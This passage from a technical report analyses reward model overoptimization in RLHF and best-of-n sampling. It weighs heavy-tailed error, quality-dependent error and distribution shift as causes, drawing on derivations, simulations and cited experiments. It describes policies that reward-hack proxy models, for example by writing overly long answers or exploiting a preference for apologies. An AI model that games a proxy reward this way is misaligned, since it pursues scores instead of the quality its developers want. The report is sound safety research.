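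Theorems 1 and 3 therefore explain why a KL penalty might fail, but not the measured curves. Gao and colleagues' policies moved many nats from the initial policy, and gold reward fell as they moved farther. The low-KL policies in the theorems would appear at the left edge of those plots, with enormous proxy reward and no gain in gold reward.

Best-of-n can't reach these policies, because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. The first policy in the example multiplies the probability of its extreme answers by about 24 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reward's tail is no heavier than e^(−x^θ), up to scale, the proxy reward from best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). This holds even when θ is below 1 and the tail is heavy. The bound doesn't cover power-law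 tails, where the maximum of n draws grows like a power of n. The paper also shows that, for the tails it covers, proxy reward stays finite under a penalty on Rényi divergence, which punishes large probability ratios more severely than KL divergence does.

### Simulated best-of-n with heavy-tailed error

Theorem 5 applies as a threshold goes to infinity, so it doesn't show whether a decline would appear at realistic values of n. Kwa and colleagues tested this by drawing V and X independently and running best-of-n with n from 1 to 65,536, repeating each selection 100 times. V was either normal or t-distributed with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. X was normal, lognormal or t-distributed with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They also tried Lévy-distributed error, which has infinite variance, so it can't be scaled this way.

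With normal error, gold reward rose throughout. With lognormal or t-distributed error, it rose and then began to fall at around n = 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations. With Lévy error, it never rose significantly above the baseline. The five declines are the best evidence that the mechanism can work at realistic values of n. Apart from the Lévy case, quality accounts for 80% of the variance in proxy reward, which is a correlation of 0.89 between proxy and gold. So even when a proxy tracks gold reward closely on ordinary answers, gold reward can start to fall within a few hundred samples.

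The sixth combination has t-distributed error with 5 degrees of freedom and t-distributed quality with 10. The paper's figure caption reports a peak at around N = 100,000 and a decline afterward, which can't be exactly right if the maximum was N = 65,536, as stated. Numerical integration of the two stated distributions gives a peak near N = 50,000, and gold reward at N = 65,536 is still within 1% of its peak value. With 100 trials, the standard error there is about 0.5 on an average of about 9, so the simulation couldn't have detected such a small fall. This combination is better counted as a plateau than as a decline.

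One of the five declines, with t-distributed V and lognormal X, isn't an example of Theorem 5. V has the heavier tail in the limit, because a lognormal tail eventually shrinks faster than any power law, so the theory predicts that gold reward will eventually recover and rise without limit. For a standard lognormal, however, the tails cross only at events with a probability of around 10⁻⁶³. For any practical n, the tails should be compared over the range of scores that selection reaches.

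Gui and colleagues ran a larger set of simulations, but only up to N = 512, with uniformly distributed quality, six levels of correlation between proxy and gold, and 20,000 candidate sets per condition. For t-distributed errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, gold reward declined at all six correlations. With 10 degrees of freedom the results were mixed, and with 30 gold reward rose steadily. All of these errors are heavy-tailed, but gold reward returns to the baseline at a rate of N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512 this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. At N = 60,000 it would still be 0.69 for ν = 30. To explain declines within the range of real experiments, the error must be considerably heavier-tailed than the definition of "heavy-tailed" requires.

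The same simulations also support the heavy-tail explanation in how the decline changed with proxy quality. Raising the correlation between proxy and gold rewards shifted the decline and made it milder but didn't remove it. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward bent down less sharply for larger proxy reward models. If larger reward models make smaller errors with the same type of tail, the heavy-tail explanation predicts this trend without further assumptions. Explanations based on reward model capacity also predict it, so the trend doesn't favor heavy tails over them.

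### A rare bonus can imitate a heavy tail

A bounded error can produce much the same curve over a limited range. For another original calculation, let V be standard normal, and suppose the proxy is perfect except that it adds a bonus of 10 to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality.

| n | Chance that the selected answer has the bonus | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
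| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.69 | 1.37 |
| 2,600 | 93% | 10.1 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 11.5 | 1.50 |
| 60,000 | almost 100% | 12.3 | 2.32 |

At n = 10 the bonus rarely appears, and best-of-n picks good answers. Gold reward peaks at about 2.29 near n = 150. As n approaches 1,000, the pool usually contains one answer with the bonus, and that answer wins whatever its quality, so gold reward falls. At n = 10,000 the pool contains about ten such answers. They all have the same bonus, so the best of them wins, and gold reward recovers. By n = 60,000 it is slightly higher than at its first peak.

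The error here is bounded, and therefore light-tailed, and it is independent of quality, yet gold reward falls by more than half. This doesn't contradict the results on light tails, because the error isn't log-concave. Unlike with a heavy tail, the decline doesn't last. A heavy tail is like an endless series of bonuses, each larger and rarer than the last. Whenever n is large enough for quality to decide between answers with the same bonus, an answer with a larger bonus appears and scores highest.

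An experiment that stopped at n = 2,600 would show a clear decline and no recovery. Averaging over prompts could also hide the recovery, because flaws with different frequencies would cause dips at different values of n. Heavy-tailed error could therefore explain a falling best-of-n curve, but so could a few rare flaws of limited size.

An experiment can also stop too early to reveal a flaw. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in how they relate to quality in the top fraction δ of their rankings, their best-of-n curves differ by at most nδ times the range of gold reward. A flaw in the top 0.001% of answers is therefore practically invisible until n reaches roughly 100,000.

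### Independent error can't push gold reward below the baseline

This limit has a short proof. Thomas and Kwa leave it as an exercise for threshold selection, and their technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), gives the solution. A slightly more general version also covers best-of-n.

Suppose that optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by w(U), where w is any increasing function that keeps the total probability at 1. First fix the error at some value x. Take two independent draws V and V′ from the distribution of gold reward. Since w is increasing, V − V′ and w(V + x) − w(V′ + x) never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. Taking the average of the product gives

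E[V · w(V + x)] ≥ E[V] · E[w(V + x)]

Because the error is independent of quality, V has the same distribution for every x. Averaging over x gives

E[V · w(U)] ≥ E[V] · E[w(U)] = E[V]

The left side is the average gold reward after optimization, and the right side is the baseline. For threshold selection, w is zero below the threshold and constant above it. For best-of-n, w(U) = n·F(U)^(n−1), where F is the cumulative distribution of proxy scores. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, w is proportional to e^(U/β), provided that e^(U/β) has a finite average. The proof requires no assumption about the tail of X.

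This argument doesn't cover PPO, because PPO can treat answers with equal scores differently. If training happens to find a bad kind of high-scoring answer first, gold reward can fall below the baseline even when the error is independent. So a PPO curve below the baseline wouldn't rule out independence, as a best-of-n curve below it would.

A reader of the original post objected to the word "catastrophic" for an outcome that is no worse than not optimizing. Thomas and Kwa replied that they took the word from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model completely losing an old skill when it learns a new one. They added that a model no better aligned than it was before RLHF would still be a bad outcome for its developer. They said they had assumed that error and quality are independent because earlier papers had already covered proxies that conflict with the real goal,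 and they wanted to show that bad outcomes are possible even under independence.

### Best-of-n uses only the ranking

Under best-of-n, the size of the winning answer's lead makes no difference. In the rare-bonus example, a bonus of one million would give the same gold rewards as a bonus of 10. Any strictly increasing transformation of the proxy leaves the selected answers unchanged, and Gao and colleagues accordingly note that recalibrating their proxies had no effect on best-of-n. Gui and colleagues express this as a formula. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of answers at position u in the proxy's ranking, where u runs from 0 to 1. Then

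average gold reward at n = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

The scores appear only through the ranking, so the curve can fall only if Q falls somewhere.

The tail of the error, however, depends on the scale. Replacing a proxy U that has normal error with e^U makes the error heavy-tailed, but gold reward under best-of-n still rises forever. Compressing a proxy with heavy-tailed error into the interval from 0 to 1 removes the tail from its scores, but gold reward under best-of-n still rises and falls as before. Neither case contradicts Theorem 5, because the theorem assumes independence, which a nonlinear transformation generally destroys.

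The most defensible claim for best-of-n is therefore that, on some scale for the proxy, the errors are both independent of quality and heavy-tailed. This is weaker than claiming that the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, and it is compatible with evidence that would refute that simpler claim. In the earlier example with t-distributed error, average proxy reward roughly quadruples between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, but Gao and colleagues' proxy scores grew about linearly with d, which implies an increase of only about 30% over that range. Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of open reward models look light-tailed. A proxy equal to something like the logarithm of a heavy-tailed score would fit both observations and still produce the decline under best-of-n.

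This flexibility makes the explanation harder to test. After the logarithm, the error is light-tailed and depends on quality, so the same best-of-n curve fits two of the five explanations equally well. Reinforcement learning is different because a nonlinear change of scale alters how much a policy gains from an extreme answer. A heavy tail that exists only on some hidden scale would not give PPO the unlimited rewards that Theorems 1 and 3 rely on. Yet Gao and colleagues' PPO runs also showed the decline.

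## The case for light-tailed error that depends on true quality

Light-tailed error could also explain the published curves if it depends on true quality. Kwa and colleagues prefer this explanation to their own theory of heavy tails. The open reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, and light-tailed error that is independent of quality should not cause a decline, yet Gao and colleagues saw one. Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and quality must be dependent. They suggest that policies optimized for high error activate features in the reward model that are undesirable by the gold standard, though they don't identify those features.

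A footnote gives two alternatives: better search methods might find heavy-tailed rewards in the open models after all, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed error while open ones don't. The second looks weak because Coste and colleagues reproduced the decline with open models, at least some of which would then need heavy tails too. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxy scores grew roughly linearly with d, which also counts against a power-law tail. Neither observation rules out heavy tails that a better search would reveal.

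### When optimization lowers gold reward

The claim that independent, light-tailed error is harmless comes from Theorem 4 of the same paper. The theorem covers the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, which reweights answers in proportion to e^(λU), where λ = 1/β. If V and X are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, this policy's average gold reward grows without limit as β goes to zero.

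A short calculation gives a more general result. Under this policy, average gold reward is

E_λ[V] = E₀[V·e^(λU)] / E₀[e^(λU)]

where E₀ is an average over the initial policy's answers. Differentiating the quotient gives

dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[VU] − E_λ[V]·E_λ[U] = Cov_λ(V, U)

The covariance is over the current policy's answers, not the initial policy's. Gold reward begins to fall when higher scores among the current policy's answers tend to go with lower quality. Substituting U = V + X gives a rate of Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X), so gold reward falls only if the error decreases by more than one point, on average, for each extra point of gold reward.

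If V and X are independent, e^(λU) factors into e^(λV) · e^(λX), so V and X stay independent for every λ. Expected gold reward then changes with λ at the rate Var_λ(V), which can't be negative. Optimizing U gives the same expected gold reward as optimizing V itself with the same λ.

This argument rules out even a temporary dip, which Theorem 4 does not. It also shows that the theorem needs independence, which appears in the heading above it but not in its statement. The tails must also be thinner than exponential, because with an exponential tail, e^(λU) has an infinite average once λ is large enough, and then no optimal policy exists.

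No other condition on the tail is necessary. Real reward models have a maximum score, so e^(λU) always has a finite average. Independent error therefore can't lower the gold reward of these policies, however heavy-tailed the error looks. If gold reward fell under exact e^(λU) reweighting, that would be direct evidence that the error depends on true quality. The test would need a very large pool of answers, because in a small pool a large λ picks the highest-scoring answer, as best-of-n does.

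Best-of-n follows a similar rule. If u is an answer's position in the proxy's ranking, gold reward changes with n at the rate Cov_n(V, log u), where the covariance is over the selected answers. Independence does less to prevent a fall in gold reward here because log u is not a sum of quality and independent noise. Gold reward can fall for a while even when the error is bounded and independent, as it does with the rare-bonus proxy. Under best-of-n, Kwa and colleagues can therefore infer dependence from light tails only if the error is also log-concave.

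*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses one condition of this kind to locate the peak for best-of-n and another for soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks among them with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). For soft best-of-n, the covariance condition is exact only as n becomes large. The paper also claims that a best-of-n curve turns at most once for any bounded gold reward. But the rare-bonus curve turns twice, and would still do so if V were cut off at some high value, which would make it bounded. The claim holds if average gold reward, as a function of proxy rank, turns at most once.

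In a synthetic experiment, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the gold reward, except among the top-scoring few percent, where they made gold reward fall as the proxy rose. Best-of-n improved at first, then got worse once n was large enough to reach those top-scoring answers. The scores were bounded, so the decline did not require a heavy tail.

### Errors that vary more for some answers

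Error can depend on true quality without biasing the proxy toward bad answers. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues describe an error that averages zero at every level of quality. True quality, V, is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. They state that average gold reward goes to 0 as the selection threshold t rises.

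With these numbers, the limit is 1. An answer without error passes only if V reaches t, which soon becomes much rarer than a large error, so nearly all the answers that pass come from the noisy middle range. Within that range, an answer with V = 1 needs an error of only t − 1, compared with t for an answer with V = 0. Under a normal distribution, the smaller error becomes increasingly likely relative to the larger one as t rises, so the answers that pass concentrate near V = 1, the top of the range.

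The lesson they draw from the example still holds. Unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough to make gold reward grow without limit, and moving the noise to worse answers makes the outcome much worse. The table is an original calculation. In its last column, answers with V between −3 and −1 have the same noise, and all others have no error.

| Threshold t | Average gold reward, noise where −1 ≤ V ≤ 1 | Average gold reward, noise where −3 ≤ V ≤ −1 |
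|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.32 | −1.01 |
| 10 | 0.57 | −1.23 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 |

In the last column, gold reward falls from 1.52 to well below the baseline by the time the threshold is so high that only one answer in 1,800 passes. Independent error can't cause such a drop under threshold selection, whether its tail is light or heavy. The proxy in this example is only less precise on bad answers, and selection picks out the bad answers that the proxy overrates most. The example also shows that Theorem 4 is false without independence, because it meets every condition in the printed statement, but gold reward under the e^(λU) policy goes to −1 instead of infinity.

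The simplest form of dependence, by contrast, can't produce a rise followed by a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let V and X be jointly normal with covariance c. They show that if V has the larger variance, then for large t

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

Gold reward then grows without limit even though the correlation between proxy and gold among the selected answers goes to zero, so a vanishing correlation is not in itself a sign of harm. The covariance rule explains this result. Reweighting jointly normal variables by e^(λU) shifts their averages but not their covariances, so gold reward is a straight line in λ that either rises forever or falls from the start. A curve that changes direction requires a nonlinear relation between error and quality, or an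 error whose spread changes with quality. The last column of the table contradicts Majka and El-Mhamdi's abstract, which extends their conclusion to light-tailed goals and errors in general.

Error can also be both heavy-tailed and dependent on true quality. In another of their examples, V is exponential with an average of 1, the error has a tail that shrinks like 1/x^k, and the largest errors go to answers with V near zero. The average gold reward among answers above a threshold t then shrinks like 1/t^k, so it goes to zero, the lowest possible value, rather than to the baseline of 1. It falls faster when the tail is lighter (larger k).

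### Right answers against wrong answers

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the idea of unequal spread to problems whose answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose that the proxy scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the means matter most when n is small and the spreads matter most when n is large. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, accuracy first rises and eventually falls toward zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover formula

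n* = exp[(μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²)]

With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 23 for a spread gap of 0.4, 260 for 0.3, and 270,000 for 0.2. Small errors in estimating the spreads can therefore change the predicted turnover by orders of magnitude.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximate crossing point, not the exact optimum. The two can be far apart. In an example calculated for this report, half of all answers are right, and scores are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3 for wrong ones. Accuracy peaks at 71% near n = 15. It falls to 64% at n = 260, drops below the initial 50% between n = 3,000 and n = 4,000, and is about 30% at n = 60,000. If right answers have V = 1 and wrong answers V = 0, the error is normal with mean zero in both groups, and only its spread depends on quality.

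To see whether real scores look like this, Yano and colleagues used several reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 71% of cases, right answers had a higher mean score and wrong answers had a wider spread, which is the condition for an eventual decline. But average accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 for each of the four reward models in their detailed results. With an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, for example, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5%. On the problems where accuracy declined, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

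The turnover may lie beyond n = 8,192 for many of the other problems. Another likely reason is that a standard deviation reflects both tails, while best-of-n uses only the upper one. On answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to two sets of math problems, most of the reward models produced scores with a longer lower tail, for right and wrong answers alike. Wrong answers with extremely low scores increase the standard deviation, but best-of-n never selects them, so the normal model overstates the danger in such cases.

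The results are good evidence that unequal spread is common, but they don't directly explain the gold-model curves. Gold reward in those experiments is a continuous score, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks for future work.

### Dependence created by the choice of scale

The error of a noisy proxy can also depend on quality merely because of the scale chosen for the scores. Suppose that U = cV + Z, where Z is noise independent of V. Then

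X = (c − 1)V + Z and Cov(V, X) = (c − 1)·Var(V)

Unless c is exactly 1, the error depends on quality even though the noise does not.

Nothing in reward modeling makes c equal to 1. Gao and colleagues recalibrated each proxy so that its predicted preference probabilities fitted the gold model's as well as possible. This is a sensible way to make scores comparable, but a well-calibrated proxy's error is not independent of gold reward. If a proxy is ideally calibrated, answers with score u have an average gold reward of u. If its correlation with gold reward is 0.7, a regression of error on gold reward has a slope of 0.7² − 1 = −0.51, so the proxy tends to overrate bad answers and underrate good ones. A plot of error against quality would therefore show strong dependence, in the direction that this explanation requires. Yet under e^(λU) reweighting or best-of-n, each extra point of proxy reward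 still brings a full point of gold reward on average, so optimization does no harm however far it goes.

A correlation between X and V is therefore poor evidence for the explanation. The sign of Cov(V, U) is more useful because multiplying the proxy by a positive constant can't change it. For best-of-n, the average gold reward at each position in the proxy's ranking is better still because it doesn't depend on the proxy's scale at all.

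### What dependence predicts

Light-tailed error that depends on true quality can fit almost any best-of-n curve. For any relation between proxy rank and average gold reward, the proxy score can be defined as the rank itself. The proxy is then bounded, so the error is light-tailed whenever gold reward has light tails on both sides, and dependence accounts for the whole curve. The covariance rule is an identity, so it can't test this explanation either. Under e^(λU) reweighting, the covariance is zero at any smooth peak, whatever caused the decline.

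The explanation is testable only if it specifies which answers have large errors. If the cause is unequal spread in the errors, proxy scores should vary more among bad answers than among equally common good ones, and this should be visible in an ordinary sample from the initial policy before any optimization. If the cause is a feature that the proxy overvalues, such as length, the answers with the largest errors should share that feature. In either case, a best-of-n curve can fall below the baseline, which cannot happen if error is independent of true quality. A curve that stays above the baseline is consistent with both dependent and independent error.

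Yano and colleagues tested such a prediction by estimating n* from proxy scores alone and stopping there. They split the scores into two normal distributions and treated the one with the higher mean as the right answers. With the same Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 samples, early stopping raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6% on the problems where accuracy had declined. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 39.4% against 39.5%. Unequal spread thus has some predictive value, although early stopping recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost since n = 32 on the problems that had declined.

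The decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw under PPO is some further evidence that error depends on true quality, because independent error can't lower the gold reward of the optimal KL-penalized policy. This inference depends on PPO behaving approximately like e^(λU) reweighting. PPO could instead improve real quality first and find independent, high-scoring errors later.

A sample from the initial policy can also miss how the error depends on true quality. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study proxies that correlate with true reward under the initial policy but lose that correlation under optimization. In their traffic simulation, the optimized policy makes cars stop indefinitely on highway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Data from the initial policy would contain almost no such behavior, so the proxy could look accurate at every level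 of quality and still give its highest scores to some of the worst outcomes.

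## The case for distribution shift

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, but the extra length doesn't improve them. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they saw optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

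Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant's name for cases where a relation between measure and goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks down at the extremes. They expect it to account for most of the β term in their formulas, which eventually makes gold reward fall without limit. Because β is smaller for larger proxy reward models, they suggest that these models are more robust on unfamiliar answers. This is an interpretation of a fitted constant, and the curves alone can't confirm it.

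By the covariance rule for e^(λU) reweighting, gold reward falls only if proxy and gold reward are negatively correlated among the current answers. If the correlation drops to zero, gold reward levels off. Distribution shift therefore explains a fall only if the unfamiliar answers with high scores are worse than the answers they replace. In the length example, extra length has to make answers worse.

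### What retraining should achieve

If distribution shift causes the decline, a new reward model trained on the current policy's answers should help. Gao and colleagues estimate how much from their reinforcement learning formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d). Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stretches, each with a new reward model. Each stretch gains R(d/k), so the total gain is

k · R(d/k) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

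This is β·d·log k more than a single reward model would give. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up, so that k stretches of length d/k take the policy a distance d from its starting point. The second assumption has some support. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew about linearly. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so it would not reduce regressional Goodhart.

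Under the formula, gold reward still peaks and then falls, but the peak comes at k times the distance, and therefore k² times the KL divergence, and is k times as high. With four reward models, the peak would come at 16 times the KL divergence and have four times the gold reward. The formula can't hold for large k, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. At a fixed d, the extra gain grows without limit as k increases, but if gold rewards are normal, no policy at that distance can gain more than 1.41σd. The formula also predicts a gain only if each stretch is short enough for R(d/k) to be positive. If R(d/k) is negative, the total loss is k times the loss from one stretch.

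A benefit from retraining would not by itself confirm distribution shift, because the calculation only requires each new reward model to restart the overoptimization curve. If errors were heavy-tailed and independent of quality, a new reward model could have its extreme errors on different answers. A policy that switched models before each curve turned down would then also keep improving.

### Fresh labels for the optimized policy's answers

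In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main proxies 70 million and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the pairs. The researchers trained a new proxy on those labels, then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. They used eight random seeds for most configurations.

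In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. In the fourth round, with PPO restarted from the initial policy, it stayed positive at high KL divergence. Retraining therefore made the decline much milder, but the improvements became smaller after the third round and some overoptimization remained in the fourth. Wolf and colleagues compare the heights of the curves, not the positions of their peaks, so their results don't test the predicted k² shift in the turnover.

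The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth round there were four times as many as in the first, so this variant combines fresher data with more data. Another variant used only the latest 1,000 comparisons and also avoided the collapse, though with just four seeds. The second result is the best evidence for distribution shift, because the fourth proxy had the same size and the same number of labels as the first, and PPO started from the same policy. If every proxy had independent errors with the same heavy-tailed distribution, the fourth curve should have looked like the first. However, the scale was small. Gao and colleagues trained most of their proxies on 90,000 comparisons, and fresh data may matter less when the reward model has already been trained on that many.

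Wolf and colleagues also tracked how closely the distribution of proxy scores matched the distribution of gold scores, after standardizing both. The match improved at first, then worsened at high KL divergence. It worsened in every round, and fastest in the first round. Distribution shift predicts this if a proxy is most accurate near the policy that supplied its comparisons. But the measure doesn't account for which answer received which score, so two reward models could match perfectly and still disagree about every answer.

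Continuing each round from the previous round's policy worked much worse than restarting. Average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The first round had already overoptimized the policy, and training against better reward models did not reverse this. Anyone applying Gao and colleagues' formula would therefore have to stop each round before gold reward starts to fall.

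### Adapting the reward model without new labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reweights the original comparisons and retrains the reward model on them. Each comparison's weight is the probability that the current policy would write both answers, divided by the probability that the initial policy would. Comparisons that resemble the current policy's output therefore count for more.

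According to their theory, distribution shift should do damage only when the reward model has limited capacity or limited data. A reward model that is too simple to represent the gold reward exactly can only approximate it, and the best approximation for the initial policy's answers is generally not the best for the current policy's answers. More data of the original kind doesn't solve this problem. With unlimited data, a reward model that could represent the gold reward exactly would be accurate on every answer that the initial policy could write.

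Their toy problem shows the mechanism most clearly. Each answer is a point in a plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. True reward rose and then fell as the reward model became less accurate on the current policy's answers. Retraining the reward model with the exact weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum by the third version.

On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The win rate was 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two. All three figures are averages over three seeds.

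The corrected weights probably did not cause this improvement. Exact weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into about 1.01, so the second reward model trained on practically the same data as the first. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy near its most recent version instead of the initial one. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. Retraining the reward model once brought it to 68.6%, and retraining it twice brought it to 71.7%. When they varied the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate stayed between 70.0% and 74.4% without a clear trend.

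*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates overoptimization with a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. The paper presents the case in a diagram, without measurements. The reward model preferred apologies before reinforcement learning began, and optimization only changed how often they occurred. The case supports distribution shift if the reward model's training comparisons contained too few bad answers with apologies to correct the preference. Otherwise, it is an example of systematic bias.

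Their remedy updates a small part of the reward model at every training step and gives it access to the policy's internal activations. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scores highest is labelled the winner and the one it scores lowest the loser, so no one supplies new labels. Such labels would tend to reinforce a preference for apologies, because an overrated apology would be the winner.

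The method still raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. With a smaller policy, it raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating only the reward model's final layer, without the activations, gave 31.0% on chat and reduced the summarization win rate to 66.9%. The reward model's accuracy on a standard test set also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy, but distribution shift concerns accuracy on the optimized policy's answers, which that test set does not measure. Huang and colleagues compare final win rates instead of tracing gold reward against KL divergence, so their results don't show whether the turnover moved.

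### Best-of-n never leaves the training distribution

Gold reward also falls under best-of-n, which is hard to explain by distribution shift. Every answer best-of-n selects comes from the initial policy, which also generated the answers in the training comparisons. Best-of-n changes only how often each kind of answer appears, and it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n.

A change in frequency can still be a large shift. If a proxy's average squared error is 0.01 on the initial policy's answers, that error could be as high as 10 on the answers selected at n = 1,000. This worst case occurs only if the errors are concentrated in the answers that best-of-n selects. The training data can do little to prevent that, because 90,000 comparisons contain 180,000 answers, spread over many prompts. The table shows how many of these should rank near the top for their prompt. The last column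 covers the 10,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues held out for testing.

| Rank among answers to the same prompt | Expected number in the training set | Expected number in the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 20 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Top 1 in 60,000 | 3 | 0.3 |

A prompt with one training comparison has a 1 in 30,000 chance that either answer is in the top 1 in 60,000. The training set contains about three such answers, probably to three different prompts. Even if the proxy overrated all such answers by 10 points and they lost every comparison, the average training loss would rise by only about 0.0003. Loss on the held-out comparisons would usually not reveal the problem either.

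Rarity here has to refer to kinds of answers. Almost every individual paragraph-length answer is so improbable that the reward model has never seen it, but reward models still score most of them reasonably well by generalizing from similar ones. They have trouble with an answer that has a misleading feature few training answers share, such as the tornado sentence that best-of-100 selected for the riddle. The training set should contain about 1,800 answers of equally high rank, but a reward model would learn nothing from most of them about tornadoes as answers to riddles.

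Two other observations count against a simple version of the explanation. If only distance from the training data mattered, policies at the same KL divergence should be equally overoptimized, but reinforcement learning peaks at a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n. The direction of any harmful shift must therefore matter too. The decline under ROUGE is also hard to explain this way, because a word-overlap metric has no training comparisons to move away from. Extremal Goodhart can still explain that decline, because word overlap may stop tracking quality when it is very high.

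### The same answers in the tail and outside the data

The tail of the error is defined over the initial policy's answers, and the training answers also came from that policy. Answers with errors far out in the tail are therefore nearly absent from the training data.

Training itself can produce this overlap. It tends to remove large errors on common kinds of answers, because these add a lot to the training loss, but errors on rare kinds add little. The loss from a wrongly ranked pair grows about linearly with the size of the mistake, so an error that is ten times as rare can be ten times as large and add the same amount to the loss. Training can therefore leave the error with a very heavy tail, although it won't necessarily do so.

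*Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a related reason why rare errors matter. It derives a formula for gold reward and win rate under the optimal KL-penalized policy. The formula contains an exponential weight that makes errors on the answers with the highest gold reward dominate. A proxy that is inaccurate only on those answers can look acceptable at small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as KL divergence grows. This holds whatever the source of the inaccuracy.

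The following original calculation shows how both descriptions can apply to the same answers. Suppose the proxy has no error on 99% of the initial policy's answers. The other 1% are unfamiliar kinds of answers, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3. Gold reward V is standard normal in both groups, so error is independent of quality. The last column differs only in that the unfamiliar answers have an average gold reward of −1.

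| Threshold t | Unfamiliar share of selected answers, equal quality | Average gold reward, equal quality | Average gold reward, unfamiliar answers worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 56% | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.66 | −0.13 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 0.64 | −0.27 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1.09 | 0.18 |

With equal quality, the correlation between proxy and gold reward over all answers is 0.96. But at a threshold of t = 4, which about one answer in 940 passes, nearly all the selected answers are unfamiliar, and these have the largest errors. As with the rare bonus, the error is light-tailed and gold reward eventually recovers, but someone who stopped the experiment early could mistake the error for a heavy-tailed one.

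The two explanations still make different predictions about the effect of new labels. If distribution shift is the cause, errors on unfamiliar answers are large because the reward model lacks comparisons that cover them, so labeling those answers should shrink the errors. If labels reduced the standard deviation from 3 to 0.3 in this example, gold reward would rise at every threshold. The heavy-tail explanation doesn't depend on where the errors come from. They could be quirks of the network that affect familiar and unfamiliar answers alike, in which case new labels might remove the known errors while equally extreme ones appear elsewhere.

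The distribution shift explanation also doesn't require error to be independent of quality. If unfamiliar answers are worse on average, selection can lower gold reward below the baseline, as in the last column of the table.

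## The case for limited reward model capacity and data

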